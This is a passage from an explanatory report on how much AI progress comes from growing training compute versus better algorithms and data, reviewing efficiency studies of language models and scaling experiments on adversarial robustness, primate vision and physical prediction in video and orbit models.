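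Among models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period. Compute grew far more among the best models, almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The score rose less than the growth in compute alone would have raised it, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model.

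That last result depends on a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the actual amount, and Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the increase was about 630-fold. With the same estimated effect of compute, that increase would explain nearly 90% of the gain instead of more than all of it. The main conclusion still holds, and Mertens and colleagues also reached it when they left out the models with estimates from this source.

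Compute mattered much less for the rest. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores, while 47% was specific to individual models. Even two models from the same developer could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. The compute needed to reach a modest score of 15%, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold among the main developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

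The data end in March 2025, and they exclude reasoning models because Mertens and colleagues could not measure the models' inference compute. When the ten excluded reasoning models are added, scale accounts for less of the progress at the frontier, although compute remains the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become standard, so a result that mostly excludes them describes an earlier stage of the field.

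### Why the shares differ

| Study | Models | Yearly fall in compute needed | Share credited to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Not estimated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 30–55% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 60–95% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold | Over 100% of the gain at the frontier, 32% of differences among all models |

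The studies' estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are closer to each other than their estimates of the shares of progress due to compute and algorithms. Compute's share is larger in the later studies mainly because developers were increasing compute faster, and these figures show no sign that methods had stopped improving. The studies also measure different things, so compute can explain nearly all of the improvement in the best models but only a third of the differences among hundreds of models, many of them small.

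The agreement on rates is partly luck, though. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the whole 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among the major developers alone, the gain was only about twofold and not statistically significant.

### How uncertain the estimates are

An article in Epoch AI's newsletter, by a co-author of the 2024 study of language models, collects estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Some methods compare the compute and release dates of models with similar ability. For example, GPT-5 appeared a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. The article's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

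The uncertainty is large enough to change whether compute or efficiency contributes more. If training compute grows fivefold a year, its share of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale is 70% when efficiency doubles each year, 41% when it rises tenfold, and 29% when it rises fiftyfold.

One source of error is that developers differ in ways that the year of publication does not capture. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined what happens when a developer's choice of compute depends on the quality of its algorithms. Suppose that developers with better algorithms also use ten times the compute, and that their models make 20% fewer errors. If half of that advantage comes from the algorithms, a regression that does not account for algorithm quality will overestimate the effect of compute. A later algorithm that removes 20%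 of errors will then seem equivalent to ten times the compute, when it is really equivalent to about 100 times. If developers with better algorithms use less compute, the regression will instead overestimate algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its article that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid this by first measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. Using the effect measured in the first two, they estimated yearly efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold. Using LLaMA 3.1, they got twentyfold, and they could not explain the difference. Their central estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold.

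Even a correct estimate of how fast training efficiency improves may not measure how fast better algorithms are invented. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI's article suggests that better training data explain much of the gain. Part of it may come from a few older inventions whose advantage grows with scale, so developers gain efficiency just by training larger models. Some apparent savings also leave out compute spent elsewhere. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT for 3% of its training compute, but it learned from BERT, and the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train that larger model.

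The studies covered here also leave out the compute used to find better algorithms. A reader of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about the vision study, objected that researchers find these algorithms by running many experiments, most of which fail. If so, the compute of the final training run is only a lower limit on what the progress required, and some of the progress credited to algorithms should be credited to compute. The size of that share can't be estimated from these studies.

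## Experiments that retrain older and newer methods

Statistical studies can only compare models that developers have already built, but an experimenter can train an old method and a new one from scratch at several compute levels and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio of the two amounts is the compute-equivalent gain. Because the experimenter sets the compute, developers' budgets cannot distort this ratio. The most complete experiments of this kind are on language models, so they are only indirect evidence about perception and simulation.

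### One change at a time

In experiments published in 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold saving estimated from published results. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. After retuning the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

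| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each main calculation, not after it | 1.87× |
| Setting the step size separately for each parameter (AdamW) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to mark the order of words (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A newer function inside each unit (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

None of these changes saved as much as a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four components predicted that reverting them together would reduce efficiency 3.55-fold, but the researchers measured a reduction of only 1.33-fold. For the full move from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model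 T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of the overlap is uncertain, because the 1.33-fold figure comes from fitted curves and the same comparison using individual training runs gives 2.7-fold. Even so, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers probably overstates progress.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other work for three things they had not tested: better datasets (3-fold), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (2-fold). This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

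### How a small gain becomes a large one

Most of the missing factor appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at many sizes. With C for compute and a floor of 1.9, the best results fitted these curves:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer has the larger constant, which is a disadvantage, but also the larger exponent. We can find its gain at a given budget by calculating the loss it reaches and then solving the first equation for the compute an LSTM would need to match it.

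| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10¹³ | None |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37× |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | About 540× |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | About 3,300× |

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, even though both methods stay the same. A researcher would have no reason to switch from the LSTM at 10¹³ operations but would be at a severe disadvantage keeping it at 10²².

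Evidence is mixed on whether the Transformer has the better exponent on other tasks. Droppo and Elibol, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, found in 2021 that it did in models of speech sounds. But a 2022 study of machine translation found that the designs it tested, including a hybrid of the two, improved in much the same way with more data.

### The Chinchilla correction

Another large gain came from dividing the same compute differently between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan's group advised developers to use extra compute mostly for bigger models. With ten times the compute, their rule gave about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the training tokens. The Chinchilla study of 2022 recommended much more data. For the same increase in compute, its fitted formula gives about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

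On Gundlach and colleagues' trend, a typical compute budget for a leading model in 2023 was 1.3 × 10²² operations. For that budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla's formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. If Chinchilla's formula is right, a developer who follows it needs 3.7 times less compute to reach the same loss than one who follows Kaplan's rule. This figure is a calculation, since Gundlach and colleagues did not train models of this size.

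At 10¹⁹ operations the two rules perform almost equally, and at 10²⁰ the gain is only about 1.2-fold. At Grok 4's training compute, the same calculation gives a gain of nearly 300-fold. The small gains at lower compute may be why the mistake lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

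### How much the extrapolation can bear

At the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The statistical estimate is 6.5 times larger than this total, and better data or many small inventions might explain the difference.

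These figures are extrapolated from very small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. By the usual rule, the largest run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% wider or narrower than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The two large changes would still account for most of the total.

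The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but very little time scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they did not test how well either design handles long documents.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by the 22,000-fold estimate's lead author, largely accepts that a few inventions became more valuable with scale. But it criticises the long extrapolation and notes that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales.

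The share could also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gains from mixture-of-experts models grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of two.

### A gain that larger runs revealed

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, retrained models at a much larger scale to test Canon layers, which mix a little of the previous three tokens into each token's representation and add less than 0.2% more parameters. The 64 runs trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and the largest runs cost about $100,000 each.

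In an earlier comparison of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic work, any gain from Canon layers was generally smaller than the random variation between runs. With at least ten times as many tokens and better text, the Transformer with Canon layers did better in every matched pair. Allen-Zhu cannot say whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference detectable. At 8 billion parameters, the Transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary one's final score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with about 28% fewer tokens, a gain of roughly 1.4-fold. The gain was similar at the smaller sizes. Larger runs made it easier to detect, but there is no sign that they increased it.

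The runs also show why the gains from separate improvements may not multiply when combined. Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to the Transformer, has an elaborate mechanism for correcting its memory and scored higher than a simpler related model at every size. When both models had Canon layers, the difference was almost gone. Much of the mechanism's benefit may have come from mixing neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly.

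Scale did not help with everything. Allen-Zhu gave the models a few sentences stating some people's birth years and others stating which people were born in the same year. Nearly all the models, including most of those with 8 billion parameters, failed on questions that required combining two of these facts, and none answered them reliably. Allen-Zhu recommends changing the training data by adding examples of such reasoning early in training.

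### Data as a third input

Two researchers compared data with methods directly in an experiment published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the newest was far larger and had been through a filter trained to recognise useful text.

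The researchers trained models on combinations of datasets and training recipes at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, choosing the best model size for each. Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, so they used ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

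Multiplying these gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but the joint improvement was about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. The researchers judged the two effects mostly independent because adding them explained 88% of the variation in test scores at one budget. When measured in compute, however, the two effects seem to overlap, much like the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

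The experiment has several other limits:

- Its largest budget was a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's.
- The researchers could tune only some of the training settings, and a different choice of recipe or collection for each year would have changed the result.
- The tests favour ordinary English prose. A 2020 collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal documents did worse than the small one from 2019.
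- Most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, so the experiment did not cover newly written expert text or text generated by other models.

It also leaves out that many better recipes keep large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which may be their main benefit. An invention that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations possible may not reduce the computation needed for a run of 10¹⁹.

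Data looks much more important here than in Gundlach and colleagues' account partly because the measures differ. They measured loss on a fixed kind of text, and better training data may barely lower that loss. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning can improve much more when the training data is selected for those subjects.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also estimates that data contributed most to the savings in training nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The rough guess is that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 8 from data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods and 2.5 from engineering.

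### When careful selection stops paying

The benefit of filtering data may shrink as compute grows, whereas the Transformer's advantage grew. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the best 3%, 10% and 30% of a collection and on all of it. Keeping only the top 3% worked best at small compute budgets, but lighter filtering overtook it as budgets rose.

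In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models repeatedly on a small sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filters they tried remained better than no filter. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the best results. Adding documents with their words in random order also improved the larger models, given enough training.

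A small model lacks the capacity to learn from junk without getting worse at everything else, while a large one can apparently separate the junk from the rest and use any information it contains. Mohri and colleagues project that, for the whole web archive, training on unfiltered text would beat training on text passed through a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute, or nearly five years away if compute grows fivefold a year. Filtering is still worthwhile for now, and the projection extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive of 240 trillion.

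Sutton would recognise the pattern, since a filter is human knowledge built into the training process. But a model trained on unfiltered text needs more compute to get the same value from a limited supply, and using more compute on the old text cannot add facts that nobody wrote down. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on obtaining new data, including on practice environments for reinforcement learning.

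Gains from better data therefore do not clearly support either side of the dispute. Designing a better filter takes an idea, testing it takes compute, and collecting expert answers takes money and people. The archives used to train AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast are earlier examples.

### Did growing compute reveal the ideas?

Someone who puts hardware first can reply that researchers found these ideas because compute was growing. Forethought argues that a large enough budget lets researchers find an invention like the Transformer without much skill, because even a badly built one would now far outperform an LSTM. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, concludes from a study of past inventions that those that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Small tests can also overstate a change's benefits. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped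 train GPT-4.5, says that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

The reply fits the Chinchilla correction well, because the two rules barely differ below 10²⁰ operations. It fits the Transformer less well, because on the fitted curves a Transformer is already six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations. An RTX 4090 could perform that many in about 13 seconds at peak speed. Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference in exponents with eight graphics processors in three days, although, unlike researchers in 2017, they knew which designs to compare.

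Canon layers are another exception. Allen-Zhu first found their benefit in models with under 100 million parameters, trained on artificial exercises that isolate skills such as combining facts. Each of these runs cost 100 to 1,000 times less than a large one. Ordinary training at medium scale had obscured the gain, so the better-designed test saved a good deal of compute. The large runs were still needed to confirm that the result held for real text.

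### What follows if compute stops growing

If most gains in efficiency depend on scale, a limit on compute, which could come from power supplies, chip production, budgets or laws, would slow progress in methods as well as the growth of models. Developers at the frontier became thousands of times more efficient through better algorithms, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ operations might have gained only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in a decade.

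There is evidence against this bleak view of small budgets. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because the target loss was fixed, researchers did not need ever larger models to benefit. They nevertheless list training compute as a possible bottleneck, because progress in algorithms has historically depended on scaling it.

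Forethought concludes that a government cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than earlier estimates implied, because fewer new methods would get around it. But if runs keep growing, it thinks government attempts to hold back new methods will probably fail, since the methods' advantages will become increasingly obvious. Forethought also warns against assuming that past rates would hold if compute were fixed. Today's budgets are far larger than those of 2017 and may have made possible inventions that researchers have not yet had time to find.

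It is therefore unclear how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI systems doing AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Progress sped up without limit in 49% of the simulations, and the largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves. But the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the acceleration.

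## Scaling experiments in vision and physical prediction

The retraining experiments on language models mostly used a single measure of performance. In vision and physical prediction, researchers have increased compute or data while keeping the method fixed, then scored the same models on several measures. The returns differ greatly by measure. For example, a video model can predict familiar motion almost perfectly, but larger versions do no better at speeds outside the training data.

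### Images altered to mislead

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that a model mislabels it. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships, and allows the attacker to shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. In early 2024 the best models labelled nearly all the ordinary test images correctly, but the highest accuracy on attacked images was only 71%. The usual defence, adversarial training, is to train the model on attacked images, which takes about nine times as much computation per training step.

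Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether scale could close the gap. They trained one type of convolutional network in eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted scaling laws to the results. They found that an earlier record-holder had been too large for its compute budget, a result similar to the Chinchilla correction. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, classified 71.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 70.7% for the earlier record-holder. Their best model, trained with more than 10²¹ operations, reached 73.7%.

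Errors on attacked images fell from 28.4% with the smaller network to 26.3% with the best one, and errors on ordinary images fell from 6.9% to 6.3%. Two runs cannot establish a trend, but in this comparison scaling reduced both error rates by roughly 8% of their starting values. The smaller network made about four times as many errors on attacked images as on ordinary ones. Adversarial training also increases errors on ordinary images, since ordinary training leaves almost none.

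The fitted laws imply that matching people on attacked images by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute, even though the task is only to sort tiny pictures into ten categories. Hardware growth alone would take about 50 years to get from the best model's compute to that level. The estimate extends the curves about a billionfold, so it could be badly wrong, but it supports the team's view that better algorithms are a more practical route than scaling.

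The laws also predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power is used. This plateau seems to come from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best model had misread. The people recognised about 64% of them on average. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the model got right, their overall score would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels, and many of these clearly showed something from another category. Without those images, the estimate for people rises to 96.5% and the model's score to 79.5%. Three raters from the research team are a small sample, but it makes sense to check whether people plateau too before attributing the limit to the method.

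### Matching primate vision

Neuroscientists use image classifiers as models of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas with which primates recognise objects. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 classifiers. They tested whether each model confused the same objects as primates did, and how well its internal activity predicted recordings from about 460 neurons and electrodes in four visual areas. In both comparisons, a score of 1 is the best possible match.

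With C as training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, the results fitted these curves:

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

match to recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

| Training compute | Match to behaviour | Match to recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 10²⁴ (far beyond the models trained) | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The match to recordings has the larger exponent, so it approaches its limit faster, but that limit is only 0.48. The match to behaviour has no limit short of perfection, but it improves slowly. Reaching a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, roughly 250,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

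Gokce and Schrimpf tried several ways to get past the plateau in how well models match brain recordings. Convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well even before training, which is evidence for the value of built-in knowledge, but Transformers reached a similar level with enough data. Models trained without labels also plateaued. Further training on adversarial images improved the match, but only along the existing scaling curve. More data helped more than bigger networks, provided the images were varied, and handwritten digits were almost useless.

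These trials make it less likely that the plateau comes from the choice of architecture or the use of labels, at least among the standard options. They don't show whether models need a different kind of visual experience, since all of these models learned from still pictures. Gokce and Schrimpf suggest including neural recordings in training. That might raise the score, but a higher score would be weaker evidence that the model processes images as a primate does, because the recordings would be part of the training data.

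### Familiar, recombined and unfamiliar motion

A world model predicts how a scene will develop, and some developers hope that video generators will become world models as they get larger. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* using simulated mechanics, where the right answer is always known. Their diffusion models generated the rest of a video from its first three frames. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve.

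Researchers trained models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos. For constant motion at familiar speeds and sizes, scaling reduced the error in the ball's speed from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring positions in pixels. When speeds and sizes lay outside the training range, the largest of these models, trained on the most data, had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. Scaling had no consistent effect on this error. A middle-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its data grew a hundredfold, and a larger model with 456 million parameters did no better.

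The result was different when the test scenes recombined familiar objects. Each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which makes 70 possible combinations. The researchers reserved ten combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

| Model | Combinations in training | Videos judged wrong on new combinations |
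|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 10% |
| 90 million parameters | 60 | 24% |

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the fall from 67% to 10% came from more varied data, not extra training compute. Making the network five times larger also cut the share of wrong videos from 24% to 10%.

Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone will not enable video models to learn physical laws. The result is convincing for their method within the range they tested, but that range is narrow. They varied model size, and with it compute per training step, only about 20-fold, whereas developers of language models have increased compute by factors of thousands. Video models might extrapolate well at a much larger scale, although these results provide no evidence that they would.

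### How to catch a model copying

A model may have low error on familiar cases because it has learned that a moving ball keeps its speed, or because it imitates the most similar training video. Kang and colleagues tested this by designing training data that would lead to different videos under each explanation.

In one experiment, the model was trained only on videos of fast balls moving right and then had to continue videos of slow ones. It tended to speed them up. When the training data also included mirror-image videos, slow balls sometimes reversed and moved left. A model that had learned the rule would not reverse a ball because of extra examples, but one that copies the closest training video might well do so, since that video could show a ball moving left.

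Another experiment tested whether colour or shape had more influence on the model's predictions. The training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When the first frames showed a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square, and it made this kind of change in all 1,400 test cases. Similar tests showed that the models matched cases by colour first, then by size, speed and shape.

However, the models did more than replay stored videos. They could generalise between their training examples, but hardly beyond them. When Kang and colleagues removed a narrow band of middle speeds from the training data, the models filled the gap correctly. They could also combine two separately learned events in one scene. When the missing band was wide, the generated balls drifted towards the speeds on either side.

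### Orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also predict accurately without having learned a general law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions in new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Kepler also predicted orbits very well by fitting ellipses, but it was Newton who found a law of force that applied to other problems too.

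To find out which kind of knowledge the model had, the team gave it new tasks with little data. Under Newton's laws, the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies determine everything else. A model that works with those quantities should quickly learn any simple function of them and apply it correctly to new orbits. This model did not, and it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

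The team then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that described its answers. Newton's formula divides the product of the two masses by the square of the distance. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of those formulas did not contain the distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's formula every time.

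The force test is somewhat harsh. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so training on orbits does little to make a model represent that mass. This cannot explain why distance was missing too. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where models learned little beyond what their training task required. Models that nearly always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

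Vafa and colleagues tested only one size of orbit model. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of its failure and found that scaling was a poor way to fix it. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. In simplified experiments, adding data helped less and less, and representing each bin with a longer list of numbers did not help, but cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal.

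The researchers then replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that the model learned to recover from its own errors. This made predictions more accurate, but the model still worked as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse. The properties of the ellipse were easy to read from its internal activity, while the force was harder to read. The force could be recovered almost exactly, with 99.9% of the variation explained, only when the researchers limited the model to the two most recent positions, which are enough to work out a velocity but too few to fit an ellipse.

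The version that worked like Kepler made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. Using more compute to improve prediction would therefore not have pushed the model toward Newton's method. Fitting an ellipse is also applying a real rule rather than copying, so a model that fails a force test lacks one particular law but may have learned another. The setup was simpler than the original, and the team looked for the force inside the model but did not repeat Vafa's tests on new tasks.

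### Physical consistency that rose with size

Some video models improve with scale. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts an abstract description of the hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes a way to test such models, borrowed from research on infants. The test shows the model a possible event and an impossible one, such as an object vanishing. The model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible event.

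*Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports results for three sizes of V-JEPA 2. As the network grew, the average score over three sets of tests rose from 61.7% to 69.1% and then to 71.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. Scores on individual tests were less regular. On one, the smallest network scored 76.6%, the middle one 96.9% and the largest 88.5%. Noticing an impossible event is also easier than predicting exactly what should happen instead.

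Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, set video generators a more exact task. Each scene contains two objects whose movements must agree in a known way. Two blocks of different mass, for example, should slide down identical ramps in the same time. If the measured times are a and b, the score is:

score = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

The score is 1 if the two blocks take equal times and 0.67 if one takes twice as long as the other. Other laws use similar comparisons, except that for projectiles and collisions the score is the share of scenes in which the right object goes further.

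| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2.5 (2 and 14 billion parameters) | 0.148 | 0.199 |
| Wan2.2 (5 and 14 billion parameters) | 0.205 | 0.419 |

Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that larger networks are not more physically consistent, but the average scores they report rose with size in both model families and doubled in one. Their stronger point is that the gains were uneven. In the Wan family, the score for sliding blocks rose from 0.31 to 0.71, while the score for collisions stayed close to zero. Models released in different sizes may also differ in training data or design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

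### Changes of method that removed a plateau

The best evidence that something other than scale was missing comes from *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which returned to Kang's simulator with the same task but a different method. Its network has the idea that objects move step by step built in. The network reduces each of the first three frames to a set of positions and sizes. The differences between successive positions give velocities, and the differences between velocities give accelerations. The network learns only how the acceleration changes, and fixed arithmetic adds everything up to find the next position. A ball at an unfamiliar speed poses no special problem because the arithmetic works the same way at any speed.

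| Method | Position error, familiar conditions | Position error, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Video diffusion model | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| New method without the motion arithmetic | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| New method without the compact positions | 0.062 | 0.151 |
| Complete new method | 0.044 | 0.057 |

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions shrank 24-fold, even though the new network has 26 times fewer parameters. The data evidently contained enough information for good extrapolation once the network had the right structure. However, people supplied that structure, and the scenes contained only one or two simple objects. Li and colleagues leave real-world video to future work. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes a somewhat richer case, in which a simulator represents the scene explicitly in three dimensions. The simulator still worked when the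 researchers removed the ground, whereas objects in videos from an adapted Cosmos model often stayed in the air.

Performance can also plateau under familiar conditions. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained and tested on the same kind of video, in which five balls bounce around a box and each collision affects later ones. A standard diffusion model, which generates all the frames together, made larger errors as the videos got longer, even though its compute also rose. A version that generated the frames in order had low, nearly constant errors. With only one ball, and therefore no collisions between balls, the two versions did equally well at every length.

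Adding denoising steps stopped helping at about 50. Going from 10 to 30 layers helped more than making the layers over twice as wide, which fits the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. *ViDecide* (2026) reports a similar contrast on puzzles larger than any in the training data, where models that generated the solution frame by frame solved 32% to 51% and models that generated it all at once solved almost none.

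Changing the training data or the objective can also help. *PISA Experiments* (2025) describes video models that predicted falling objects better after further training on simulated drops, with larger gains on simulated tests than on real videos. In *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025), researchers rewarded a video model for motion that obeyed Newton's laws. The model then did better on drops that were higher, throws that were faster and ramps that were steeper than those in its training data. Without the rewards, its error in acceleration nearly doubled under those conditions.

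### Seeing, predicting and drawing

A video model has to see the state of a scene, predict the outcome and draw it, and a viewer cannot tell from a wrong video which step failed. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these steps using pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one picture a box sits just far enough over a table's edge to fall, and in the other it stays. A model passes a pair only if it gets both pictures right, so random guessing would score 25% and always giving the same answer would score zero.

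The best of 11 video models averaged 18.3%. When the prompt included the correct outcome, that model's score rose to 73.7%, so most of its failures did not come from an inability to draw the event. The image also contained the necessary information, since a program-writing AI agent that measured the objects in it came close to finding the exact tipping point. Adding a physics engine to the agent's measurements changed only 4 of 761 predictions. The video models' main weakness therefore seems to be detecting the differences of a few millimetres that determine the outcome and using them to predict it.

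Kang and colleagues had suspected that pixels are sometimes too ambiguous for accurate physical prediction, for example when a ball barely fits through a gap. The agent's success makes this explanation less likely for most of the pairs. Luo and colleagues instead blame the training task, because predicting the next frame rewards a plausible picture even when the outcome is wrong.

### Finding the cause of a plateau

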